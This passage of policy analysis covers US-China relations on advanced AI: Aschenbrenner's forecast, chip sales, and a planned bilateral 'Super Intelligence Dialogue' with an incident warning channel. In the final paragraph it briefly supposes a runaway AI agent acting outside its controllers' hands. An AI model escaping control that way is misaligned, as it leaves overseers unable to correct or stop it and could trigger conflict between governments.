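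Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since its deadline has not passed. He was right that officials would become much more interested in the most capable models. But he expected fear of China to make the government protect its lead and bring the labs closer to it. Instead, the Trump administration approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China and excluded a leading lab from military work. A government preparing to bring the labs together would probably have done neither. A serious attack or a sudden Chinese advance could still quickly change the administration's attitude.

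The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk. At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The two governments had also agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

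Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit the pace of development, and neither government has agreed to halt any AI training. Bessent warned against illusions about the countries' differences, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.
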